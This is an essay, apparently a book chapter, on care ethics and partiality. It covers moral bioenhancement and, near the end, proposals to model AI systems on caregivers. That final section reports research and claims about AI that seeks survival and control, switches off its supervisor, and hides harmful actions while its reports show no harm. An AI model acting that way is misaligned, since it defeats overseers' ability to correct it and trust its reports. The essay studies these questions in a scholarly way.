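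The third condition leaves most of the room for partiality. If feeding strangers would leave my own children hungry, I would be giving up too much. It is less clear whether we should judge each gift separately or add them up. A comfortable family may be able to give $600 without giving up too much, but the same argument applies again next week, and after twenty weeks the family will have given $12,000. Judging each gift separately makes the principle extremely demanding, but judging the total requires us to know when a family has done enough, which the phrase "too much" does not specify.

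The reviewer describes Collins's principle as a version of the principle of rescue. It closely resembles the principle behind Singer's pond example, that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Collins's principle may require less sacrifice from the helper, but neither principle includes distance or prior acquaintance as a condition.

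Collins still gives special weight to family and friends. She thinks a man who never visits his lonely mother in a nearby rest home neglects a weightier responsibility than he has to the other residents. But she explains this by the value relationships have for the people in them. She even suggests that we have reason to form a "relationship" with a poor person by supporting institutions that help him. This is a very loose use of the word, since the two might never communicate. She could make the same point more simply by saying that his interests matter.

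### Piano lessons or six operations

Suppose Nadia has $600 to spare. It would pay for either a year of piano lessons for her nine-year-old daughter, Leah, who would enjoy them, or operations to restore the sight of six strangers abroad, at $100 each. If the lessons are worth 5 units of good to Leah and each operation is worth 20 to the patient, then counting everyone's good equally, the operations do 120 units of good and the lessons do 5. To prefer the lessons, Nadia would have to give Leah's good more than 24 times the weight of a stranger's.

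Suppose instead that Leah is losing her own sight, and that her operation would cost the whole $600 because she lives in a rich country. The totals are 120 for the strangers and 20 for Leah, so equal weights still favour the strangers, but the choice feels very different. The verdicts below follow from each view as its author states it, though several authors leave room for judgment.

| View | Leah's lessons or six operations? | Leah's sight or six operations? |
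|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight rule | Operations | Operations |
| Noddings in 1984 | Lessons are permissible; giving is optional | Leah |
| Noddings later | Lessons are permissible, but Nadia should care about the strangers and could support a tax to help them | Leah |
| Slote | Nadia should give something, though perhaps not this $600 | Leah |
| Held and Robinson | The strangers have a claim, which institutions may meet better than Nadia can | Leah |
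| Engster | Operations, through a local clinic | Leah |
| Collins | Operations, unless Nadia has already given a great deal | Leah |

Engster's verdict on the piano lessons depends on his view that care is mainly about vital needs, basic capabilities and relief from suffering. These plainly include sight but probably not piano lessons. Collins's verdict changes in the second case because letting Leah go blind would be too great a harm.

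Care ethicists agree that Nadia should save her daughter Leah's sight, but a rule-based impartialist can agree too, for the same reason that he could let Miriam stay with Daniel. The views differ more clearly when neither patient is family. Suppose Nadia can treat only one of two strangers, treating either would be equally burdensome and equally beneficial, and one of them is in the room with her. Slote would say that she has a stronger obligation to the one she can see. So would Noddings in 1984, because that person can respond to her. An impartialist would see no difference in obligation unless the patient's presence affected what Nadia could achieve, and Collins's principle does not support a difference either.

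Noddings's early view and Slote's therefore remain opposed to impartialism, but they are also the most open to the objection that they treat the limits of our attention as limits on what we owe. Noddings's later view is much more partial about households than about governments, so it resembles Quiggin's division of domains. Held still denies that morality rests on impartial foundations, although her concern for everyone brings her practical conclusions closer to those of impartialists. Engster and Collins have come closer still. They can tell Nadia to pay for the operations despite the distance, but an impartialist who allows parents some special concern for their children could give her the same advice for much the same reasons.

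## Whether stronger impartial concern would be a moral improvement

Nadia might decide that she ought to pay for the six operations but find that she cannot bring herself to, because strangers abroad do not move her as her daughter does. Some philosophers think we should look for ways to change people in this respect, with drugs if necessary. They call this *moral enhancement*, which means deliberately changing people, by biomedical or other means, to improve their moral motives or conduct. If more impartial concern would make Nadia a better person, some of the partiality that care ethicists defend may be a weakness that we could one day treat.

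### The proposal

In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) counts a change as moral enhancement if we can reasonably expect it to leave a person with morally better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. His examples are modest and involve weakening *counter-moral emotions*, which are bad motives or interfere with good ones, such as an aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse to violence. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas (2011) imagines James, a judge with a racist upbringing who knows that his feelings still incline him to sentence African-American defendants more harshly. James could take a drug to reduce this bias, and care ethicists have no reason to think that doing so would make him morally worse.

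Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want a much larger change. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) identifies altruism and a sense of justice as the core moral dispositions and urges research into biological ways of strengthening them. They think human concern evolved for life in small groups with simple tools, and is dangerously weak now that a few people could kill millions. They also think it is easier to do harm than good, since most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few people ever get the chance to save as many lives at once. *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017) applies the same diagnosis to climate change and global poverty. They do not claim that drugs would work better than education or political reform, and they accept that safe and effective drugs may never exist.

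Their case for strengthening impartial concern can be set out like this:

1. People in rich countries do much less than they should for distant and future people.
2. One reason is that their concern for such people is too weak.
3. A change that strengthened this concern would lead them to do more.
4. So the change would make them morally better.
5. So we should look for safe ways of bringing it about.

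Many care ethicists could accept the first two steps. The fourth is harder to accept, because a person who gains one good motive may lose another. Douglas's definition allows for this by comparing whole sets of motives. He also says that the best motive for a judge may be a kind of legal reasoning, while the best motive for a parent may be love, and that more sympathy would probably not improve someone already overwhelmed by it. Kittay, quoted in *Towards a feminist global ethics*, writes that an ethics of justice requires impartiality, whereas an ethics of care respects partiality. If she is right, we cannot assume that a more impartial person is a better one.

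Specialists have not agreed on what moral enhancement should enhance. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and grouped their arguments into six categories, one of which concerned whether agreement was even possible. Persson and Savulescu partly avoid the problem by treating moral enhancement as a stronger motivation to do what one *thinks* is just and beneficial. But that would be no improvement in someone with terrible beliefs. Douglas mentions Heinrich Himmler, who thought morality required him to suppress any sympathy for Jews. Persson and Savulescu say that rational reflection will have to resolve serious moral disagreements, and whether morality is basically impartial is one of these.

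### Strength and spread

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan doubt that we need biomedical enhancement. They compare hostility to outsiders to the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect a predator. In their view, people develop narrow loyalties when they grow up amid signs of threat and become more inclusive when they are safe and prosperous, so better institutions would widen their concern.

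Persson and Savulescu reply that nepotism thrives even among the rich and powerful, because power, high status and attractive partners are scarce in even the safest and richest society, and families compete for them. They also doubt that persuasion or social pressure could make parents impartial between their own children and other people's, as some utopians since Plato have hoped.

They distinguish the strength of our concern for others from its unequal spread, which they call *stratification*. Someone's concern may be weak for everybody, or strong for her family and almost absent for strangers, and they think many of us have both faults. They hope future drugs will strengthen concern, but they know of no biomedical way to spread it more evenly. They do not expect oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, to do this.

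A drug that only strengthened concern could make favouritism worse. Kudlek (2021), in *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism*, cites studies in which oxytocin and serotonin strengthened people's preference for their own group. She suggests that parents with enhanced altruism might prefer tiny gains for their own children to massive gains for many others. Persson and Savulescu accept this danger and rely on moral education and institutions to direct the extra concern. They add that these methods work only if people have enough concern to begin with. If that weren't so, social reform could make even psychopaths care about others.

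When the philosopher John Harris worried that moral enhancement might weaken kinship ties, Persson and Savulescu answered that it would do so only to the extent that those ties lead to nepotism and similar injustice. This change would fall far short of impartial beneficence, the disposition to promote everyone's good equally. But in a passage that Kudlek quotes, they take a two-level view, describing common-sense moral principles as "literally false" and worth following for their good consequences. So they may let Nadia favour Leah, but only while the results are good.

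### Nadia's thirty hours

We could change how a person weighs people near her and people far away in at least three ways. We could strengthen her concern for both in proportion, strengthen it only for those far away, or weaken it for those near her. These changes have very different effects when time is short.

The following figures are invented to illustrate this. Nadia has thirty free hours a week, which she divides between herself, her daughter Leah and voluntary work for strangers. She gives weights of 5 to her own good, 4 to Leah's and 1 to that of all the strangers taken together. Each further hour on anything is worth less than the one before, at a rate that leads her to divide her time in proportion to the weights. (This happens if the value of time spent on something grows with the logarithm of the hours.)

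| | Weights: Nadia, Leah, strangers | Hours for Nadia | Hours for Leah | Hours for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 5, 4, 1 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Concern for all others doubles | 5, 8, 2 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Only concern for strangers rises | 5, 4, 6 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Only concern for Leah falls | 5, 1.5, 1 | 20 | 6 | 4 |

If Nadia's concern for everyone else doubles, she gives up five of her own hours, and four of them go to Leah. She is more altruistic but just as partial, since she still gives Leah four times the weight she gives the strangers. This is the effect Kudlek fears.

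If only Nadia's concern for strangers rises, they gain nine hours, four of which come from her daughter Leah. Nadia loves Leah as much as before, but Leah loses time because strangers now matter more to her mother than they used to. If Nadia applied the equal-weight rule to every decision, Leah would get hardly any time, because there are so many strangers.

Weakening Nadia's love for Leah is the worst of the three changes. Leah loses six hours, of which Nadia keeps five for herself and the strangers gain one. The change might make Nadia more impartial between Leah and the strangers, but it would be absurd to call it an improvement. An impartialist should reject it too, unless people's concern for themselves also fell.

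More concern for strangers need not take anything from Leah. Nadia could treat Leah's twelve hours as a commitment and divide only the other eighteen. With the weights in the third row, she would keep about eight hours for herself and give about ten to strangers. She would lose some of her own leisure, but Leah would lose nothing unless Nadia became too tired to be good company. There would also be little conflict if the strangers needed money that Nadia could easily spare, or if Leah wanted less of her mother's attention than she was getting. Concern for strangers is most likely to displace care for those close to us when we have little time or money left over, as a single parent with two jobs might.

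### Can one person's care be enhanced?

Manea (2018), in *Enhancing Care*, applies care ethics to these proposals. She argues that care is relational and depends on context, so enhancing it in individuals could do more harm than good. It would overlook the "webs of care" in which people live and the institutions that shape what they do for each other. This casts doubt on the third step of the argument, because a stronger motive in one person may not lead to better care. Noddings's account suggests a more radical objection, that no change in Nadia alone could create a caring relation if the cared-for has to respond before there is one.

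A defender of enhancement can reply that a hearing aid cannot create a conversation either, but it may help someone take part in one. Noddings's carer has to be attentive and let her motives shift towards the other person's needs, and perhaps a drug could make both easier. In any case, Persson and Savulescu mainly want help for people whom Nadia will never meet. She could not have a caring relation with most of them whatever her motives, and Noddings came to think that caring-about is often all we can offer such people. Manea's point is still a good reason to doubt that a drug would make Nadia better at looking after anyone.

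Another objection is that caring well takes skill. Carter (2017), in *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement*, quotes Robert Sparrow's remark that only an exceptionally good drug could restrict our love to things that deserve it. The right act depends on the situation, so an automatic feeling may lead us to the wrong one. Blum's argument about noticing rough play in a park, though not about drugs, suggests a similar objection from care ethics. A drug might change how much weight Nadia gives to different people without helping her discover what would benefit any of them, which is often the difficult part.

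In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) answer a related charge from Harris by arguing that effective moral bioenhancement requires moral reasoning. They would use drugs alongside moral education. Carter adds that people who are naturally very sympathetic do not seem to reason worse than others. More concern might also improve attention. A man who misses the rough play because other people's children bore him could notice it if he cared more about them.

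This reply works when people fail to notice a need because they are indifferent. But Ruth, the nurse with two patients, cared a great deal and still missed the cup that Mr Hale could not reach. Even if her concern for both patients had increased equally, she would not have known that he was thirsty. The skill objection therefore shows that stronger concern is not enough for good care, a point Persson and Savulescu can accept.

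### Leah's complaint

Leah has a different objection if her mother's new concern for strangers leads her to give them four hours a week that she used to spend with Leah. Douglas argues that we could not oppose moral enhancement on the ground that it systematically imposes "morally gratuitous disadvantage" on others. Better motives usually benefit other people, and when they do not, the loss may serve a moral purpose. Leah's loss serves such a purpose, since strangers get the time, but she may still have a complaint. Douglas assumes that the person enhanced chooses it freely, to make the case for enhancement as strong as possible. Leah did not choose her mother's enhancement, and she had been relying on her mother to remain the sort of person she was.

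In *Moral enhancement and the good life*, Zohny (2018) describes Beneficent, a woman who takes a drug called Altruix. At first she is kinder and more generous, and her own life improves. Later she gives away more and more of her time and income, sells most of her furniture and loses touch with her friends and family. She donates a kidney to a stranger and cries herself to sleep over other people's suffering. Zohny uses the case to show that a change can improve someone's motives and still be very bad for her. A care ethicist would also ask how the change affected her friends and family, whom Zohny mentions only in passing. If one of them was a child or a sick parent, it is doubtful that Beneficent's motives improved overall.

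There is also an impartial reason to worry about children whose parents neglect them for strangers. Wrage says we need good parental care to become capable of concern for others' well-being. If a drug made parents neglect their children in this way, the next generation might care less about strangers than this one does.

The enhancer can say that parents often change in ways that leave them less time for their children. A mother may train as a doctor or join a campaign against a dangerous factory, and few of us think she needs her child's permission. This is true, but we do expect her to make sure that somebody looks after the child. The enhancer could accept the same condition, and Nadia could keep her twelve hours with Leah or find out whether eight would be enough.

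Arguing that the strangers gain more than Leah loses would be less persuasive. A care ethicist may agree and still think that Leah has a special claim on her mother. Denying this claim because the total good is greater would assume the impartialism in dispute. The care ethicist also cannot assume that Leah is entitled to every hour she used to have with her mother. If Leah is happy and well looked after with eight hours, it is hard to see how her mother's greater concern for strangers has wronged her.

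### Who needs to change?

Persson and Savulescu think it plausible that women are generally more altruistic than men. They suggest that we could make men more moral by making them more like women, or more like men who resemble women in empathy and aggression. This reverses Kohlberg's apparent ranking of the sexes. But it relies on the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's claims about empathy, and researchers have found only small sex differences in related moral traits.

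Puka's and Card's criticisms of care ethics give a further reason for caution, though neither was writing about drugs. Some women may put others first because they have learned to expect little for themselves. Joan, who gave up her job and savings for her brother Martin, does not need more altruism. A drug that strengthened everybody's concern for others in proportion to what they already had would lead her to sacrifice even more. If moral enhancement is ever possible, the people who most need it are those who, like Martin, care too little about others compared with themselves, and they may be the least willing to take it.

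Powell and Buchanan would rather change institutions, which they say can get people to act as if foreigners were of equal moral worth, even if they cannot love or empathise with them. Tronto and Kittay would probably agree that we should not rely on each exhausted carer's feelings to solve world poverty. Care ethicists also have reason to ask who would decide what counts as an improvement. Douglas reports that in 1969 the physiologist José Delgado hoped electrical brain stimulation could produce a less cruel and happier human being. Within months, other scientists were defending its use to put down civil rights riots.

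Persson and Savulescu reply that, in a democracy, people have to vote for better institutions. International agreements on poverty and climate change have been under discussion for decades without winning wide acceptance, and few rich countries meet the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. This is a strong reply to the view that institutions make people's motives unimportant.

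Voting takes very little time, and a tax of 1 per cent, such as Noddings suggested, would hardly stop most parents from looking after their children. The enhancer would need a person to care enough about strangers to vote for that tax, which she could do without feeling for each of them what she feels for her daughter. Care ethicists have less reason to oppose this than any other proposal for stronger impartial concern.

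### Pills for parents and partners

Some philosophers have considered drugs that would strengthen partial care. In "Parental Love Pills" (2011), S. Matthew Liao discusses pills that parents might take to feel and behave more lovingly towards their children. He asks whether such love could be authentic, and how the pills would affect a parent's duty to love a child. Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Savulescu argued in 2012 that couples should be free to use drugs to strengthen their attachment, and that couples with children may sometimes be obliged to.

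Savulescu recommends more concern for strangers in one place and stronger marriages in another. An impartialist can consistently want both if children do better when their parents stay together. Kudlek makes a similar point about a negligent parent who becomes more altruistic only towards her own children. A utilitarian can welcome the change because it helps the people it affects and harms nobody else.

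A care ethicist who objected to impartial enhancement merely because it used a drug would have to object to these drugs too. She would do better to consider how a drug affects the relationship. A father might feel nothing for his baby after a frightening birth, though he feeds and washes her conscientiously. If a pill helped him take an interest in her, the baby would respond, and her response might sustain his interest after he stopped taking it. Slote could approve of the father's new empathy, and Noddings could approve of the relation it made possible. Noddings might add that he already deserved credit for caring for the baby when he didn't want to.

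Before prescribing anything, though, we should ask why the feeling is missing. A mother of twins who has barely slept for three months may seem cold towards them, and a few nights of paid help might do more for her than a pill. This is an inference from Kittay's view that carers need support, but it fits Manea's complaint that advocates of enhancement focus too narrowly on individuals.

Manea criticises Savulescu on similar grounds. She says that in a 2009 talk he deplored the divorce rate and explained it in evolutionary terms, ignoring the social and economic changes that have allowed women to leave marriages they no longer want. A love drug might help two people who have drifted apart, but it might also keep a wife content with a husband who exploits her. Baier's test for bad trust asks whether the wife's trust would weaken if she knew what her husband was relying on. The test would be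 useless in this case, because the drug might stop her trust from weakening whatever she knew.

The same drug can also affect people differently because of their past relationships. In a 2010 study that Manea cites, Jennifer Bartz and colleagues gave men oxytocin and asked them about their mothers. Men who were less anxious about attachment remembered their mothers as more caring than they did after a placebo, but more anxious men remembered them as less caring. This gives reason to doubt that a standard dose could reliably produce love.

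### How people judge impartial helpers

If Nadia became more impartial, other people might treat her differently. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) asked online participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge people who faced a choice between helping one relative and helping many strangers. In one story, Janet can spend a weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses after a flood. In another, a grandmother can pay for her grandson's car repairs or give the money to a health charity abroad. Participants read what one person had chosen or recommended, and why, then rated that person's character and suitability for various roles.

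The table shows the differences between ratings in three of their studies as effect sizes (*d*). A positive figure means that participants preferred the person who favoured the relative. The table excludes other participants in the two later studies, who judged people who would or would not kill one person to save many.

| Rated as | Study 1 (192 people) | Study 2 (461 people) | Study 3 (235 people) |
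|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| A spouse | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| A boss | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| A political leader | −0.42 | −0.26 | 0.00 |
| Moral | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Participants thought the impartial person would make a worse friend and a much worse spouse, but not a worse political leader. In two studies, they thought she would make a better leader. They consistently rated her as much less loyal, but did not rate her as less moral. In a trust game where they could send a partner up to 30 cents, they sent roughly 18.5 cents to both the impartial partner and the partial one. In a game in which each player could cooperate or cheat, 71 per cent cooperated with the impartial partner and 72 per cent with the partial one.

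The stories in the two later studies may exaggerate how much people dislike impartiality. Participants rated someone who gave an opinion about what a woman called Amy should do. The impartial person said that more happiness for more people was more important than *any* duties Amy had to her mother or grandson, which Railton's Juan would never say about his duties to Linda. Participants may have disliked this flat dismissal of family duties, and might have felt differently about someone who said that Amy owed her mother a visit but that the flooded families needed her more that weekend.

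Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young found a harsher moral judgement of the impartial choice in "What We Owe to Family" (2020). Their participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative when neither person had to choose between the two. But they thought someone who helped a stranger instead of a relative was less morally good and less trustworthy than someone who did the opposite. This reversed when the person had a role that required impartiality. Perhaps Everett's participants were less critical of the impartial choice because it helped many strangers and so did more good.

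In "Biased Benevolence" (2022), Kyle Fiore Law, Dylan Campbell and Brendan Gaesser found that people judged helping distant others less morally acceptable when it meant not helping someone closer, even if it did more good. Participants also cooperated less with such a helper. But in a 2021 experiment with nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries, Everett, Clara Colombatto and colleagues found that people put more trust in leaders who took an impartial view of who should benefit during the COVID-19 pandemic.

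These experiments cannot show whether partiality is right. Everett and colleagues suggest that we want friends and partners who will help us even when this does not do the most good. If so, people who rate an impartial spouse lower may be thinking of what they would lose by marrying her, and the strangers she would help are not among the raters. Most people have also approved of kinds of favouritism that we now think unjust. An impartialist can accept all these findings as measures of what we like.

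The findings do matter for predicting what moral enhancement would do. Friendship and marriage depend on what each person expects of the other, so if Nadia's husband comes to think that she would always leave him for a more useful cause, the marriage may suffer even while she stays. Impartialists have to count this loss, and people seem to anticipate something like it. Douglas mentions a survey about enhancing nineteen traits, in which people were least willing to enhance their own empathy and kindness.

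The contrast between spouses and leaders also fits Douglas's remark that the best motives for a judge and a parent may differ. But a woman may be both a mother and a minister, and a drug she took for her work would still affect her at home.

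## AI systems modelled on caregivers

Several researchers think the engineers who train AI systems should use caregivers as their model. Engineers can try to shape a system's motives before anyone depends on it, whereas a drug for a mother or a minister would have to change motives she already has.

### Hinton's mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems. In August 2025 he told Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas, that AI should have "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that he wants people to stop trying to dominate AI and take the part of the baby. His argument is roughly this:

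1. AI systems will become much more intelligent than people.
2. Intelligent AI agents will soon adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control.
3. So people will not be able to keep them obedient.
4. The only case we know of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.
5. So we should build AI systems that care about us as a mother cares about her baby.

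Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes Hinton as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He also thinks most AI systems with maternal instincts would choose to keep them, because they would not want us to die.

The fourth step is doubtful, since a brilliant civil servant may obey a dull minister. Hinton can reply that the minister could dismiss the civil servant, and that we will have no such hold over a superintelligent machine. But babies have little control over their mothers either. A baby's crying gets its mother out of bed, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and whether it is vaccinated. Hinton is describing a powerful being who responds to a weak one's needs. Under his proposal, we would rely on the machine's concern for us once we had lost control of it.

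Hinton's point about keeping the instinct is better. A mother who loves her son would not take a pill to stop loving him. But this leaves open how to produce such concern in a machine, and how to stop later training from weakening it by accident. Hinton answered "Not really" when someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun.

In October 2026, when he gave the Vienna Gödel Lecture, Hinton complained that developers train AI on everything and then use human feedback to suppress its bad tendencies, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*. He compared this to painting over a rusty car. He suggested showing a system no bad behaviour until it had learned enough about good behaviour to recognise the difference.

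### Objections to the maternal model

Long before this, Sarah Hoagland had objected to Noddings's use of mother and child as a model for other relationships. *Helpless machines and true loving care givers* (2005) offered a feminist critique of robots that designers present as friendly, understanding partners. A 2026 column on TechCentral.ie calls Hinton's metaphor sexist because it assumes care is feminine and brings in an ideal of self-sacrifice. The column adds that a small, privileged group builds these systems, and that hiring more women would not stop the systems from serving whoever pays for them.

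*AI does not need "Mothers". It needs maturity* (2026) accuses the men who built unregulated AI of passing their responsibility to mothers. It mentions a similar caricature, the Albanian prime minister's announcement that the country's AI minister was pregnant with 83 digital assistants for members of parliament. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who also spoke at Ai4, thought Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

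Hinton's defenders can answer some of these criticisms. Ruddick held that men can be mothers in her sense, so we could replace "mothers" with "parents" and keep the rest of the proposal. The charge of evading responsibility is also not quite fair to Hinton, since he wants a regulator for AI like the ones that approve medicines.

The objection about self-sacrifice is harder to answer, partly because of Hinton's other views. The abstract of his lecture, in TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), says that he sees no reason why AI systems cannot have subjective experiences. Yet he says of AI, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." The objection applies only if such a system has interests of its own, since otherwise nobody is exploited. If it does have them, we would be deliberately making something like Joan, who gave up her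 savings for her brother and thought this was what good sisters do.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, make the related complaint that people expect AI to serve human goals while ignoring its own. They reverse Hinton's roles and make people the parents. Developers would begin with strong guidance and gradually hand over decisions, negotiating with the AI as it proved cooperative. Mossakowski and Grass admit that this carries considerable risks, but think continued control is more likely to provoke a rebellion. The comparison with children is least reassuring at the end of the process, because a grown child is about as strong as other adults and has to obey the same laws, whereas people might have no way to restrain a grown-up AI that turned out badly.

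### Catering and caring

The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that a good caregiver supports another person's growing ability to act for herself rather than aiming at a fixed outcome. A father who teaches his daughter to cook, for example, has not failed if she becomes a carpenter. In most engineering, by contrast, the designer knows what result she wants.

*Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, describes a 2025 article in which Brian Christian compares the history of AI training to care. To make a robot that helps people dress, for example, programmers would once have written out each of its movements. They could instead specify a reward, such as a point for every button fastened, but the robot might then collect points by fastening an empty shirt. Later methods let a system learn from demonstrations, and then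 from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better.

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, explains that Christian sees two similarities between our relationship with AI and care: training an AI is like raising a child who will have to act independently in a changing world, and AI may eventually become more capable than us and look after us. Christian also stresses that carers often act against what someone wants at the moment for that person's own good.

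Training a system on people's judgements takes their responses into account, as Noddings would want, but the judges are often not the people the system will serve. For example, a judge may prefer the quicker way of helping a man into a shirt, even though it might hurt his sore shoulder.

Rousse is concerned about what AI does to people's capacity to care. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned of "human enfeeblement", in which people hand so much work to machines that they forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks we could also lose the habit of caring about anything. He describes four skills we need to practise: letting something unexpected matter to us, putting a vague concern into words, committing ourselves without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. He says current AI systems mostly *cater* to people by giving them what they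 ask for, and he wants designers to support the four skills instead.

Suppose Viktor, a 74-year-old widower, asks an AI assistant to write to his sister declining her lunch invitation. A system that caters to him will write a charming refusal. One that follows Rousse's advice might ask what puts him off, help him say it in his own words, and leave the decision to him, so that even if he still declines, he will have thought about his sister.

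This could be very annoying. If Viktor has arthritis and needs a letter typed, a system that keeps trying to develop his powers of expression has missed his need. Rousse's skills help a designer see what an assistant might damage, but not which of Viktor's errands matter to him in this way. Rousse also says that caring as such is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business, so he adds that ethical care must respect accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination.

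### Putting care before reward

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tries to build a very small version of what Hinton proposes. He argues that a machine has to learn care before it can be a mother, so in his experiments a "mother" network raises a "child" network and then leaves.

The child acts in a simulated world where people become thirsty. When somebody asks for water, the child has two steps in which to bring it. It earns a reward for a task of its own, which Balogh compares to playing a video game, and a token of thanks worth 3 for bringing clean water. Sometimes the water is poisoned and the child has to replace it first. The mechanism works like this:

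1. Balogh fixes a scale of harm in advance. A step that harms nobody scores 1, a *lapse*, in which someone waits too long for water, scores 0.2, and poisoning someone scores 0.
2. The child learns a score *g*(*s*, *a*) = 1 − *C*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. Here *C* is the lowest level of harm that the child can be sure of not exceeding if it starts with that action.
3. Only consequences for the people concerned train this score. The child's own reward has no influence on it.
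4. The child may choose only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring ones if none does. Its own reward decides among the actions that remain.
5. During the upbringing, the mother blocks harmful actions and substitutes correct ones, and the child learns to reproduce her scores.

The table shows the scores when someone is waiting, the water is poisoned and two steps remain.

| Action | Score for this step alone | Score looking ahead | Permitted |
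|---|---|---|---|
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Do a faster version of its task | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| Give the water | 0 | 0 | No |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Doing its own task harms nobody yet, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it.

Balogh uses a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. If the penalty for neglecting someone is *c* points, the child will prefer neglect whenever its own task is worth more than 3 + *c*. With a penalty of 100, a task worth 104 is enough. Fixed weights had the same problem in Godwin's fire, where enough readers could always outweigh the rescuer's mother.

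The veto also has a drawback, because it ranks every harm on the list above every good that is not on it. This is fine if the child's task is a video game, but not if the task is something important that whoever wrote the list forgot to include.

### What Balogh found

In a preregistered test, Balogh ran the child from five random starting points. After the mother left, he moved the child from a world with two people to one with four and raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60. The child never caused more harm than was unavoidable.

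He then added a voice that influenced the child's scores and always reported that everything was fine. When this voice had 35 per cent of the influence, the child's permissions stayed correct for all 1,500 steps. At 40 per cent, the guarantee failed after 27 steps. Harm came later, once the child had discovered what it could now do with impunity.

In another experiment, Balogh trained three networks on a task that pushed harmful and harmless speech closer together in their internal representations. He accepted a training step only if the network could still make all the required judgements. The networks then went through 486 short episodes without causing avoidable harm.

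A different preregistered test failed. Its score included only immediate consequences, and one of the five runs kept causing avoidable harm. Balogh also admits that two of his criteria for success were badly chosen. One required harm to be lower than the minimum possible in that world.

Balogh acknowledges other limits. When he gave the child a way to switch off its mother, the child had reason to use it unless the thanks for helping were worth at least about 82 per cent of the reward for its own task. The veto does not protect the supervisor. If two people ask for water at once, or the water can run out, the old scores permit harmful actions. Hinton predicts that a system would choose to keep its care, but Balogh has no general result on this, and he leaves language models for later work.

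In the most worrying trial, the child could hide what it was doing. A child that had learned from reports hid at almost every step and caused about twenty-two times the unavoidable harm, while the reports showed no harm. A child whose score depended on people's actual condition did not do this, but Balogh says even this method would fail if the child could fake the relief itself.

Balogh judges whether an action was acceptable by what happens to the thirsty person. But care ethicists might find his solution to another problem ironic. An early version learned about two people, Anna and Béla, by name, and then failed a newcomer, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. Balogh solved this by sorting actions and situations into twenty-seven roles, which record things like how much time is left but not who is asking. In Benhabib's terms, the child treats everyone as a generalized other. This works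 well for water, which any thirsty person needs, but it would work much less well for Viktor, whose reasons for avoiding lunch depend on his history with his sister.

Noddings's motivational displacement requires the child's motives to shift towards other people's needs, but the child still ranks its game as highly as ever, and the veto stops it from playing. Balogh's system is closer to Miller's Kantian duty to care, which requires action but not affection.

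### Does a carer have to feel anything?

Noddings allowed that a carer's receptive state need not be emotional, so a machine's lack of feeling would not automatically rule it out as a carer. A chatbot can pick out what matters in a message about a bereavement and respond to it. But engrossment and motivational displacement both seem to require a carer with plans and energy of her own to put aside, as Viktor's sister does when she spends her Sunday cooking for him. A chatbot that has no plans gives up nothing by talking to him all night, and it will not be tired or hurt if he is rude.

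Rousse quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "computers don't give a damn". The TechCentral.ie column cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who says that maternal instincts depend on human chemistry and physiology. Hinton would probably dispute Haugeland's remark. In the abstract of his MIT CSAIL talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, he promises to address the idea that AI systems cannot have emotions or genuine desires, and claims that most people have a completely wrong theory of subjective experience. He can also answer Thagard by saying that he needs only something that does the same job as the instinct. Nobody has settled whether AI systems feel anything, but how much this matters depends on what we want from them. To survive alongside a superintelligence, we need it to protect us reliably, whatever it feels, but reliable protection is not enough for someone who wants to matter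 to somebody.

*Can AI care?*, a care ethics paper, concludes that we should also ask about our own relation to AI and the properties we attribute to it. These attributions affect how people receive its replies. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues showed people AI-written replies and varied whether they believed a human had written them. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. If Viktor's comfort depends on believing that someone feels for him, and nobody does, the chatbot comforts him by misleading him.

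### Loneliness and dependence

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports controlled studies in which a conversation with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as one with a person, and more than watching YouTube. Participants who used a companion daily for a week also felt less lonely. The relief depended especially on whether the chatbot made them feel heard, which is roughly what Noddings hopes a carer's attention will do.

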